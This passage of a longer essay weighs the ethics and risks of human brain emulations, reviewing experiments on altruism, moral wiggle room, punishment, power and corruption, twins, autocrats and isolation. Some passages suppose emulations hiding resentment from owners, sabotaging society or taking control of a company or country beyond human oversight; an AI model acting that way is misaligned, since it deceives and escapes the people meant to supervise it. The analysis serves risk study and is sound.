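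Dividing moral worth among copies is much harder to defend. If each of 1,000 copies has a thousandth of a person's moral worth, torturing one of them for 1,000 hours is no worse than torturing a human for one hour. A sadist could make the torture count for even less by starting more copies. A thief who secretly copied a living woman 999 times would reduce her vote and moral worth to a thousandth of what they were.

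Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. *Replication Ethics* relates the question to the value people place on diversity, which suggests that 1,000 identical lives might be worth less than 1,000 different ones. But these copies stop being identical almost at once, and we already treat identical twins, who begin as a single embryo, as two people with a full vote each.

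Dearnaley accepts that the copies or society would need rules for dividing what they share. A better starting point would be to divide only what is limited, such as savings and political power, and to protect every copy fully from harm. Making new copies wait 18 years for a vote, as children do, would be hard to apply. At k = 1,000, 18 subjective years pass in less than a week, while 18 calendar years would leave a copy without a vote for 18,000 subjective years. Limiting how many copies a person may make would avoid this problem but restrict her freedom before she had done anything wrong.

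### Abuse that nobody sees

Good laws would do little to protect an emulation on a private server if the server's owner told no one about her. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation, or copy her illegally without being detected. Sandberg suggests that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, and that encryption might keep intruders out. But encryption could also stop an inspector from discovering that the owner was torturing the emulation.

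Chomanski compares creating an emulation to accepting a genie's offer to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a device hidden in her body. The device would let one man alter her personality or kill her. Accepting would be fine if everyone were perfectly just, and monstrous if everyone were cruel. In the real world, whether accepting is right depends on whether institutions can stop the man from abusing his power.

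He doubts that licences and inspectors would be enough, because the officials would have their own interests. He cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations spend their earnings on competing protection agencies, or choose which country to belong to, so they could leave a bad protector.

This could work well for an emulation with a job, but a captive on a private server has no wages and no way to call for help. Chomanski replies that secret laboratories would need many staff and resources, and that agencies might look for unusual energy use. That would probably expose anyone running 20,000 GPUs, but an owner could keep a distilled mind at home if it needed only a handful of GPUs. At k = 1,000, a captive would also experience 83 subjective years between monthly inspections.

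Mistreating emulations could also endanger people outside the server. Dearnaley argues in the comments on his post that technology makes sabotage more effective, so even a few skilled people who hate an advanced society are a serious threat to it. A reader answered that owners could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. That might work on emulations who complained openly, but it would teach the others to hide their resentment.

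Resetting an emulation would erase her memory of a grievance without removing its cause. If she later found records of 10,000 deleted predecessors, she would have good reason to fear her owners. Her kindness wouldn't necessarily keep her obedient, either, because she might take risks for other copies' freedom that she would never take for her own.

### Agreeing to limits before the scan

A volunteer could accept some limits in advance, much as submariners accept months of confinement. She might agree that her copies will run at human speed, accept monitoring by supervisors and never edit themselves, and each copy would remember agreeing. Chomanski adds that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire protection agencies before they are scanned.

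Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent, because OpenMind would have to manipulate her before she could agree to it. A volunteer avoids this problem if she decides before anyone has edited her. Their other objections still apply. Consent should be informed, but she can't know what life as an emulation is like, and her supervisors can't tell her about tests that depend on deceiving her. She could agree to deception in general, as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo, but that would hardly cover making her believe that her children had died.

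Sandberg raises a harder case in the Live Science interview, in which an emulation volunteers for a painful and lethal experiment, expecting her supervisors to delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. He notes that current research ethics forbids such experiments even on willing scientists, but that ideas about acceptable suffering have changed before. The suffering copy might also change her mind halfway through, because she is not the one who wakes up afterwards.

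Any advance agreement weakens with time. After ten subjective years, a copy's values may have drifted, and the woman who made the promise is dead and can't release the copy from it. Supervisors could start a fresh copy and ask her, but she would speak only for the woman as she was before those ten years. Asking each copy to renew her consent every subjective year would be fairer, provided nobody had edited her to say yes.

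She would also need somewhere to go if she refused. If refusing meant deletion, she would be agreeing under threat of death. At $8,000 per subjective hour, keeping her running in retirement would cost about $70 million per subjective year. Her supervisors could pause her until hardware became cheaper, but she would have to trust them, or their successors, to start her again. A law could require developers to set that money aside before the scan, which would also discourage them from creating people they couldn't afford to keep.

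## Laboratory experiments on human altruism

How much control an emulation would need depends partly on how the original person behaves when kindness requires sacrifice and nobody can enforce it. Economists and psychologists study this with simple games played for real money, in which most people give something to strangers. Many give less when they can avoid finding out whom they hurt, or when others contribute nothing, and leaders with more power take more for themselves. A few extra seconds of thought make little difference on average, but no experiment has given people nearly as much extra time to think as a fast mind would have.

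### What people give to a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep it all. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined 616 versions of the game from more than a hundred papers. Dictators gave away 28% on average, but few gave close to that share: 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. Those who gave anything gave about 44% on average.

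This spread matters more for copies than for ordinary employees, because a thousand hired strangers would include both generous and selfish people, while a thousand copies of one person would all have the same character. On these figures, a firm that chose the person at random would have more than one chance in three of picking someone who keeps all the money. The firm could test candidates first, but one game is a rough guide, since the participants whom Park and colleagues interviewed did not always make the same choices when they played again two weeks later.

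Generosity also depends on what else the dictator is allowed to do. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of his results, but found that dictators give less if they can also take money from the other player. The economist John List had shown this in a 2007 experiment, *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. In his ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave something. When they could also take a dollar, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to five dollars, 10% did. Some dictators in the ordinary game may therefore give because they are reluctant to pick the meanest option. An emulation who could get into other people's accounts would have much meaner options than keeping a gift.

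People also tend to give more when others can see what they give and when they know something about the recipient. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that giving fell by about half when even the experimenter could not tell who had given what, although not every later experiment found such a drop. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy raised the average gift from 18% to 27% just by revealing family names. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify the recipients and learn something about them, the average rose to 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave away more than half. An emulation who knew her human clients only through lines of text that arrived days apart, in her time, would be in a situation closer to the anonymous experiments.

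### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked whether generous dictators care about the other person or only dislike being knowingly unfair. Each dictator chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player, or $5 for each. In the ordinary version, 74% chose the even split.

In a second version, dictators still saw their own payoffs but not the other player's. The $6 option might leave the other player with $1 or with $5, and dictators could find out which for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click. When the hidden payoffs matched those in the ordinary version, only 37% of dictators chose the even split.

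Each group had only about 20 to 30 dictators, but later studies support the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it with a design that kept the choices secret from the experimenters as well. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else. People were about 16 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could avoid this information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

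An emulation would often have a better excuse for ignorance than these players had. At k = 1,000, asking a human how a decision had affected him and waiting one minute for the answer would take nearly 17 subjective hours. If 40% of people won't click a free button, many emulations would probably skip a question that takes them a working day or two, and they could tell themselves they were only being efficient.

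Sharing a decision gives people another way to avoid blame. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version of the game with two dictators, in which the third player gets the bad outcome only if both choose the selfish option. Either dictator could therefore protect the third player by giving up a dollar. But about two thirds chose the selfish option, compared with about a quarter of those who decided alone.

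A team of copies could divide up harmful decisions in the same way. Identical copies would have less excuse, because each could predict that the others would choose as she did, but they might not want to think about that. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people can hold on to biased beliefs much more easily when all their peers share them. Copies of one person would start with the same biases, and a group made up only of those copies would have nobody to point them out.

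### Paying to punish cheats

Generosity declines faster in groups than in individuals. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an allowance to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their money. Contributions usually start at around half the allowance and fall from round to round as people see others contributing less.

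Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. They ran ten rounds with this option and ten without it. Some groups stayed together, while others changed every round. Many players punished free riders even in the changing groups, where they could not expect to benefit if the free rider later contributed more.

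Their second experiment, which *Nature* published in 2002, ruled out future benefits more strictly. The 240 students played in groups of four and never met the same person twice. Each student received 20 units a round, and every unit contributed to the fund paid 0.4 units to each member of the group. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 units on every unit, while the group gained 0.6. Students could also spend one unit to take three units from another member as punishment. Over six rounds, 84% of the students punished somebody, and in about three quarters of all punishments an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. In the last round without punishment, 59% of students contributed nothing, while in the last round with it, 39% contributed their whole allowance.

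How well punishment sustains cooperation depends heavily on what it costs the punisher and how much it takes from the target. In an internet experiment with groups of three, a player could pay one unit to take three from a free rider, three to take one, one to take one, or three to take three, depending on the arrangement. Only the first arrangement kept cooperation going. Humans who tried to punish a fast, well-defended emulation would probably harm themselves more than her, as in the second arrangement. They might still be angry enough to do it, but on this evidence it would not keep her cooperative.

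Punishment also depends on victims noticing that they were wronged. *Do humans really punish altruistically* argues that flaws in earlier experiments made people seem more willing to punish on behalf of others than they are. In an experiment that removed those flaws, victims of unfairness punished the person responsible but witnesses did not. If this holds more widely, uploads who saw another upload cheat a human might do nothing, so the policing among uploads that Wyeth hopes for would protect uploads better than it protected humans.

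### Whether more time to think makes people kinder

A fast emulation could think for hours about choices humans make in seconds. The extra time should make it kinder if first impulses are selfish and reflection corrects them, but less kind if first impulses are kind and reflection produces reasons against them.

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak supported the second view in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). In one of their experiments, students in groups of four each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among the group. Half the students had to decide within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least ten. Among those who kept to the time limits, the students who had to hurry contributed 15 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait.

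Rand and his colleagues explained this with what they later called the social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life people meet the same partners again, and how they treat them has consequences, so cooperation usually benefits them and becomes a habit. They carry the habit into laboratory games with strangers, where it doesn't benefit them, and they notice the difference when they have time to think. If they are right, this would be a reason to worry about fast minds, because an emulation would have plenty of time to notice which kindnesses nobody could return.

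#### The 21-laboratory replication

In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment on 3,596 people in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with advice from Rand. People who had to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more, so the results are consistent with no effect and make a large one unlikely.

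The results differ mainly because the two teams treated people who missed the deadline differently. The original analysis left them out. In the replication, 66% of the hurried group took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of the other group answered too soon. People who decide quickly tend to contribute more whatever their instructions, so dropping the slow ones from the hurried group leaves an unusually generous group. The Danish laboratory's results show how large this distortion can be.

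| Average contribution, Danish laboratory | Told to hurry | Told to wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53.5% | 61.0% | 7.5 points lower when hurried |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 73.3% | 60.0% | 13.3 points higher when hurried |

Across all the laboratories, the second method produced a difference of 10 points in favour of haste, close to the original 15. But this method compares different kinds of people, so it can't show that haste made anyone more generous.

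The replication can fairly be criticised for barely testing the original finding, since most people in the hurried group ignored the instruction. The instruction did still speed people up. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the other group between 22 and 34. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* reports a sharper contrast, with averages of 5 and 28 seconds among about 1,600 people. In that study, the people who had to wait contributed slightly more, 6.5 units out of 10 compared with 6.2.

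#### What later meta-analyses found

Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 experiments found that encouraging intuition raised cooperation by about 6 points. A 2020 meta-analysis added 36 new experiments and kept all participants in the comparison, including those who had disobeyed instructions, and the effect fell to 2.2 points. Almost all of that came from six experiments in which telling people to rely on emotion instead of reason raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. A single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

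The six exceptions are hard to interpret because, as Capraro (2019) notes in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, when instructions mention intuition or deliberation, people may do what they think an intuitive or deliberate person is supposed to do. Most people associate emotion with warmth and reason with calculation, so the participants may have been following that stereotype. Still, the experiments suggest that telling an emulation to set her feelings aside could make her less cooperative, even if giving her more time did not.

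All of this concerns cooperation, in which a generous choice can also raise the total for everyone. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020) studied plain giving, pooling 60 experiments with more than 12,000 people. It found that encouraging intuition had no overall effect. People became more selfish in 57% of the experiments and more generous in 43%, but most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper also checked whether opposite effects in different people were cancelling out, and found little evidence of this.

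Experiments that make it harder to think have also had mixed results. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that people who had to do a distracting task at the same time cooperated less and were less likely to punish partners who cheated. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* adds that the distraction did not change spiteful or hypocritical punishment, and that time pressure and distraction have not always had the same effects. Emulations would have no spare working memory, so copies who had to do many tasks at once might enforce fairness less well than copies who could do them one at a time.

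#### Different people, different effects

Time pressure may affect what people look at more than what they want. *The Games We Play* recorded which payoffs players looked up before choosing. In the dictator game, people under time pressure tended to look up their own payoff first and often decided before checking the other person's. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, time pressure made people look more at the other player's payoff. A fast emulation would have time to look up every payoff, which should remove selfishness caused by haste but wouldn't help with people who prefer not to look.

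D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, suggest that how thinking affects generosity depends on how readily someone imagines other people's viewpoints. They had 652 people, mostly students in northern Italy, choose among three ways of dividing 96 points between themselves and three others. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the poorest player 6, while the most generous gave them 24 and 12. Among people who said they often took others' perspectives, those who spent longer deciding chose slightly less generously. Among people who seldom did, the slower ones seemed more generous, but that difference could have been chance.

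One possible explanation is that empathetic people think of the others at once and then notice the cost, while less empathetic people need time to think of the others at all. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers measured how long people took but did not control it, and people also take longer over choices they find difficult. A questionnaire on sympathetic concern, rather than perspective-taking, gave the opposite pattern, which is a reason for caution in choosing volunteers for emulation by their empathy scores. The most generous choice cost only 18 euro cents.

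The original claim that haste makes people more generous now has little support. Some people may be kinder on impulse and others on reflection, but a deadline of a few seconds hardly changes how generous the average person is. This removes one specific reason to fear fast minds and one to expect them to be good.

The time-pressure experiments are much weaker evidence about long reflection. Capraro points out that people can spend as long as they like on the instructions before the clock starts, so even a hurried player may have thought the choice through. The slow groups also mostly took only about half a minute. At k = 1,000, an emulation has almost three hours to think in ten seconds of clock time. She could use it to reread every message from the person affected, or to write a long justification for ignoring that person. Comparing choices made in 12 seconds with choices made in 27 cannot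 show which she would do.

The social heuristics hypothesis holds that everyday experience forms people's habits, so it also predicts that people who grow used to partners who reward selfishness should become selfish by habit. Experiments on time pressure cannot test this prediction. If it is right, an emulation who spent subjective years in a market where she could cheat humans without consequences might lose her cooperative habits without ever reasoning her way out of them.

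### Leaders who can pay themselves

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, tested how power affects people. Participants assigned as leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. They could choose options that benefited the group or options that raised their own pay but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders had either one follower or three, and some had more options to choose from. Having more followers and having more options each led leaders to abuse their power more.

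The longer list complicates this finding, because a leader with more ways to abuse her position has more opportunity to do so even if power hasn't changed her character. The effect of extra followers is harder to explain away, and it is more relevant to emulations, since a single emulation might make decisions that affect millions of people.

A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over several rounds and measured their honesty and hormone levels. Leaders who scored high for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. An employer who selected an honest volunteer for emulation might see good behaviour early on and wrongly conclude that it would last. Abuse was greatest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, though this result is more tentative because testosterone levels were not assigned at random.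 But an emulation's hormone levels would be settings in a program, and errors in them could affect its behaviour.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if being a moral person mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This gives more support to careful selection. The two results may be compatible, since a test for honesty and a questionnaire about moral identity measure different things, and the fading that Bendahan's team observed took several rounds to appear. Giving people with a strong moral identity the same power over many sessions would make it easier to choose between the two results.

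These experiments also leave the leader dependent on others. Everyone goes home at the end, and the experimenter, who has more power than any leader, limits what leaders can take. No follower loses more than part of a session's pay.

### Twins as the nearest thing to copies

Experiments on identical twins offer indirect evidence of how a person might treat an exact copy of herself, which nobody can test directly. In *Cooperation and Competition Between Twins* (1999), Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins cooperated with each other more often than fraternal twins did, though far from always.

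This supports the idea that copies would get along unusually well, but it doesn't show that similarity is the cause. Identical twins are often closer friends than fraternal twins, and people who play a hundred rounds with someone they live with, or will see at family gatherings, may cooperate out of ordinary reciprocity. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test identical twins who grew up apart and didn't know who their partner was. If those pairs cooperated no more than strangers, the twins' friendship would be the better explanation.

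Identical twins resemble each other much less than copies would. They have the same genes, but chance and experience wire their brains differently from before birth, and they have different memories. David Cesarini and colleagues (2008), in *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game*, studied Swedish and American twins who played the game with strangers. Genes accounted for only about 10% to 20% of the differences between people in how much they trusted a partner or repaid one. Identical twins can therefore differ a good deal in generosity, while two newly started copies would not, because they would also share every habit and memory.

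This could change which choice is better, as well as how the players feel. Suppose two copies play a single round with the same payoffs as the emulation and the human who traded information: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for the cheater and 0 for the cooperator if only one cheats. Let q be the probability that the partner makes the same choice. A player who cooperates can expect 3q points, and one who cheats can expect q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating has the higher expected score when q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. For two fresh copies who faced the same choice at the same moment, q might be close to 100%, which twins with separate lives would rarely reach.

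Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, and cheating earns more whatever the other does. But if a person finds the argument convincing, their copies will too, and will cooperate without needing affection, reputation or punishment. As the copies' experiences diverge, q will fall. The argument also gives copies no reason to cooperate with humans, whose choices would not mirror theirs.

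Shulman's argument about superorganisms also concerns copies who accept deletion for one another, whereas twins in these games can lose only money. People do sometimes risk their lives for a sibling, but no ethics committee would let a laboratory stage that choice. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because a deleted copy might have a backup and a dead twin would not.

### Small sums, short sessions and equals

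The sacrifices in these experiments are tiny. Players in the 21-laboratory replication could lose at most $2 by being generous, and fairness in the hidden-information game cost $1. People have still rejected unfair offers and shared money with strangers in experiments with much larger sums, up to three months' income, so their generosity is probably not just carelessness with small amounts. But an emulation would give up far more than three months' income if she declined to take control of a company or a country, and few of the players had to choose between a stranger's welfare and their own survival.

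The sessions are also short. Most experiments finish within a couple of hours, and Fehr and Gächter's students played six rounds with punishment and six without it. Yet contributions to a common fund can collapse within ten rounds, and the honest leaders in Bendahan's experiment behaved worse as the game went on. Because behaviour can change this much within hours, the experiments give little basis for predicting how people would behave over a subjective century. Their behaviour could decline further, or it could recover once they had lived with the consequences. An experimenter could run an emulation for longer, but this would involve the deceptions and confinement that Bradley and Saad object to.

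The participants are also equals. They think at the same speed and live under the same laws, and someone who is the dictator for ten minutes may be a recipient in the next experiment. Even when they are anonymous, they bring habits formed by living among neighbours who can help or hurt them. Nobody has run a dictator game in which the recipient takes several months, as the dictator experiences time, to answer a question, or in which the dictator has not needed another person for fifty years.

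## Records and surveys of people with power, in isolation, or willing to be uploaded

Some people have ruled countries for decades, lived in a sealed chamber for more than a year, or given a kidney to a stranger. Their behaviour is evidence of what an emulation might do in similar conditions. But these people may have been unusual to begin with, because rulers usually fight for their positions, space agencies choose the chamber crews, and kidney donors volunteer.

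### Honesty and sacrifice for strangers

In a 2019 study in *Science*, Alain Cohn and colleagues tested everyday honesty with more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. According to The Economist, a research assistant would walk into a bank, museum or police station, hand a wallet to an employee at reception, say he had found it in the street, and hurry out. The team then counted how many employees contacted the owner.

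According to the University of Michigan, where Cohn works, employees reported 40% of the wallets that held no money and 51% of those that held about $13. They reported 72% of wallets with a much larger sum, which the team tried in only three countries. In 38 of the 40 countries, people reported wallets with money more often than those without. The University of Zurich says many economists and members of the public expected the opposite.

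The researchers think people care about seeing themselves as honest. Keeping a wallet full of cash feels like theft, while ignoring an empty one is only careless. Concern for the owner seems to matter too. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that employees were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained a key, which was useful only to the owner.

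Everyone in the study worked at a reception desk, where colleagues might have been watching, so the results may overstate how honest people are in private. An emulation who wanted to think of herself as honest would have a reason to behave well even when nobody could catch her. But this would restrain her only from acts she recognised as dishonest, and running an extra copy of herself on a client's idle computer might not feel like stealing.

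Giving a kidney to a stranger is a much greater sacrifice, and fewer than one American in a million does it in a given year. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 people who had done this or something similarly rare with 207 who hadn't. The 347 included 132 of these kidney donors, along with other organ donors, bone marrow donors, aid workers and people who had risked their lives in a rescue. Five of the six groups scored higher than the comparison group on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes reluctance to exploit others. The exception was the liver donors, of whom there were only 12.

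The researchers also asked 275 of the participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, and to choose between keeping money and giving it up for people at various places on the list. Most people give up less for those further down, roughly according to the formula

v = V/(1 + dN).

Here v is the amount someone would give up, N is the recipient's place on the list, V is the amount they would give up if distance made no difference, and d is how steeply generosity falls with distance. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a d about a quarter as large as the comparison group's. For instance, if V is $80 and d is 0.05, someone would give up about $13 for the hundredth person. If d is 0.0125, they would give up about $36.

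A fast emulation might spend subjective years among other emulations and hear from humans only occasionally, so humans could rank lower on her list. If she had a donor's low d, she would lose less of her concern for them. But she might still side with her own copies in a dispute. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* reports that such donors care more than others about preventing harm but are no less loyal to their own group.

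Donors are an extremely small and self-selected group, and the researchers tested them after they had donated, when the experience may have changed how they saw themselves. Giving a kidney is also a single act, which surgeons supervise and most people admire. It is good evidence that someone will make a sacrifice for a stranger, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat strangers in their power.

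### Whether autocrats ever serve the public

Dearnaley's warning about uploads relies on the record of autocrats. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) compares economic growth under each of 661 autocrats, in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, with the average across all countries and years. By chance alone, growth should have been significantly better than average under about 2.5% of the autocrats and significantly worse under another 2.5%. It was significantly better under 3.3%, which is consistent with chance, but significantly worse under 6.8%, which is more than chance would explain.

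The test behind these figures picks out extreme cases. About 90% of the autocrats were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than average, so the figures don't show that only 3.3% governed well. Rizio and Skali also ranked 1,268 leaders by growth and divided them into five equal groups, which gives a fuller picture.

| Growth while in office | Share of autocratic leaders | Share of democratic leaders |
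|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 26.6% | 13.8% |
| Second fifth | 21.1% | 18.9% |
| Middle fifth | 17.3% | 22.6% |
| Fourth fifth | 16.5% | 23.4% |
| Highest fifth | 18.5% | 21.4% |

Autocrats were almost twice as likely as democratic leaders to preside over very poor growth, but only slightly less likely to preside over very good growth. The claim that almost no autocrat serves the public well is therefore too strong, if growth is the measure.

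However, the successful autocrats may not deserve the credit. Rizio and Skali found that growth in their countries was no different in the five or ten years after they took power than before, whereas growth fell when the worst autocrats took over. Easterly and Pennings, in *Shrinking dictators*, borrowed a method used to assess schoolteachers and concluded that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor measure of the leader's contribution.

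Growth is also a poor measure of benevolence. A ruler can make a country richer while imprisoning his critics, and he may want prosperous subjects only because he can tax them. The economist Mancur Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit, who has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing. An emulation whose copies did all the work would not need to tax humans, so it would lack even this selfish reason to keep them prosperous.

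Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for 32 years, amassed about $5 billion while the average income fell by at least half. A ruler can also do great harm without stealing. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that affected millions of people because nobody could stop him from imposing a disastrous policy. Choosing an honest person to emulate would reduce the danger of theft much more than the danger of disastrous policies.

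### Personal rule and long rule

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth under autocrats who answer to a ruling party, an army command or a legislature with growth under autocrats who have hardly any limits on their power. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.3% a year in autocracies with institutions that limited the leader and 1.4% where one person or a small elite held power. Democracies averaged 2.4%.

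They then followed countries over time, allowing for recent growth and global events. By some measures, countries that moved from democracy to personal rule lost about 1% of national income in the first year. In the main results, only two of the six measures of personal rule showed a clear loss, and the measures often differed on which regimes counted as personal. But wherever autocracies did worse than democracies, the loss was concentrated under personal rule. This suggests that the danger comes more from a lack of checks than a lack of elections.

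Long rule may make matters worse. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. The longer a ruler had been in office, the lower growth, the higher inflation and the weaker democratic institutions tended to be. They suggest that subordinates become afraid to deliver bad news, and that the ruler realises this, stops trusting them, and replaces independent colleagues with relatives. In the published version (2014), they add that repeated success may change a ruler's personality.

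The two sets of results on long rule are hard to reconcile. Rizio and Skali found significantly poor growth under 5.8% of autocrats who ruled for more than ten years, a slightly smaller share than among all autocrats. But they averaged growth over each ruler's whole time in office, which could hide a good start followed by a decline. Rulers who last for decades are also unusually good at keeping power, and they grow old, so an emulation might not decline as they do.

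An emulation in power would probably also be short of honest advice. If her advisers were her own copies, she might hear few objections, even if none of them feared her. At k = 1,000, she could live through a reign as long as Mobutu's in less than 12 days. She would be used to ruling without criticism when humans had hardly begun to measure the effects of her first decision.

### Monarchs who inherited power

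People who seize power are probably more ambitious and ruthless than most, so their conduct may reflect their character more than the effects of power. Hereditary monarchs partly avoid this problem because they inherited power. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs of 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They relied on an early twentieth-century historian's ratings of the monarchs' mental ability, so they had to rule out that he had rated rulers highly because their countries did well.

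Ottinger and Voigtländer solved this problem by using inbreeding. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this tended to reduce their children's mental ability, so monarchs' ability varied partly by accident. Carlos II of Spain, for example, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicted, they estimated that a substantially abler monarch (by one standard deviation) gained 16% more territory and 14% more urban population during a reign. Where a parliament or other institution limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference.

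Abler monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles, so some of their success came at their neighbours' expense. Their ability was mostly intelligence rather than kindness, and they had grown up expecting to rule. Still, if the contrast between limited and unlimited monarchs also holds for kindness, developers' choice of whom to emulate would matter a great deal if that person were to have unchecked power, and much less if other people could overrule her.

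### A year and a half in a sealed chamber

In June 2010, six men entered a set of connected modules in Moscow and spent 520 days simulating a flight to Mars. They had windowless living quarters, limited food, regular work and, for most of the mission, delayed communication with the outside. An emulation at k = 1,000 would live through 520 days in about twelve and a half hours.

In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) report that all six crew members completed the mission without a serious breakdown. On average, the crew were in good spirits. But one man reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, although he reached mild or moderate depression in only about a tenth of them. Another developed insomnia that worsened over time and made him slower and less accurate on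 attention tests. A third drifted onto a 25-hour day, and a fourth began taking long naps, so these two were often asleep when the others were awake. Only two of the six showed neither distress nor disturbed sleep.

The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 with one another. Two of the men made 85% of the reports. Conflicts with mission control were most frequent around the simulated landing, when the crew had the most to coordinate with people outside. Basner and colleagues suggest that giving crews more independence might reduce such conflicts. A fast emulation's human supervisors would be in mission control's position, and their replies would seem far slower to her than any message from Earth did to the crew. Yet giving her more independence would remove some of the supervision meant to keep her safe.

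*During the Long Way to Mars* reports that the organisers selected the six Mars-500 crew members from volunteers, considering their physical and mental health, language and occupation. The crew had also trained together. In an earlier Russian experiment, three groups who hadn't trained together shared a similar facility, and one man left after 63 days, probably because of a conflict at a New Year party. An unselected person might therefore cope much worse than the Mars-500 crew.

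Even among the six, the questionnaires may have missed some distress. The man who reported depression had scored 25 out of 100 on a test of how much people exaggerate their good qualities, while the others scored between 56 and 81. Three of the others reported no symptom of depression on any of 74 weekly questionnaires. They may have been unusually cheerful, but they may also have left out symptoms to please mission planners.

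Basner and colleagues found that most of the differences between the men appeared early and lasted, so a shorter trial might identify people who would cope badly. But *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that a crew who spent 105 days in the same facility showed no change in stress or sleep. Some problems may therefore take longer to develop, and a three-month trial might miss them, though the comparison can't prove this because the crews were different.

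The Mars-500 men always had five companions, knew when the mission would end, and could have left at any time. The questionnaires measured mood and conflict, not generosity. Mars-500 therefore provides little evidence about whether isolation makes people less kind, and none about a subjective century of isolation, which is 70 times as long as the mission.

### Who approves of uploading

Some AI safety researchers worry that uploading would attract selfish people who want to use it to gain power. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for signs of this among 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited online. The participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's activity to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated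 whether he had acted morally and whether the law should allow what he did.

They also filled in questionnaires about three traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people in a calculating way), psychopathy (which includes callousness and impulsiveness) and narcissism. The table shows how closely these and two other measures correlated with approval. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

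| Measure | Correlation with approval of the upload |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |
| Willingness to harm one person to save several | 0.26 |
| Disgust at sexual situations | −0.32 |

A correlation of 0.18 is small, with Machiavellianism accounting for about 3% of the variation in approval. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 16% of the tenth who most approve of uploading would also be in the most Machiavellian tenth, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. The researchers reasonably conclude that antisocial people might adopt uploading disproportionately, but most enthusiasts would not be especially manipulative.

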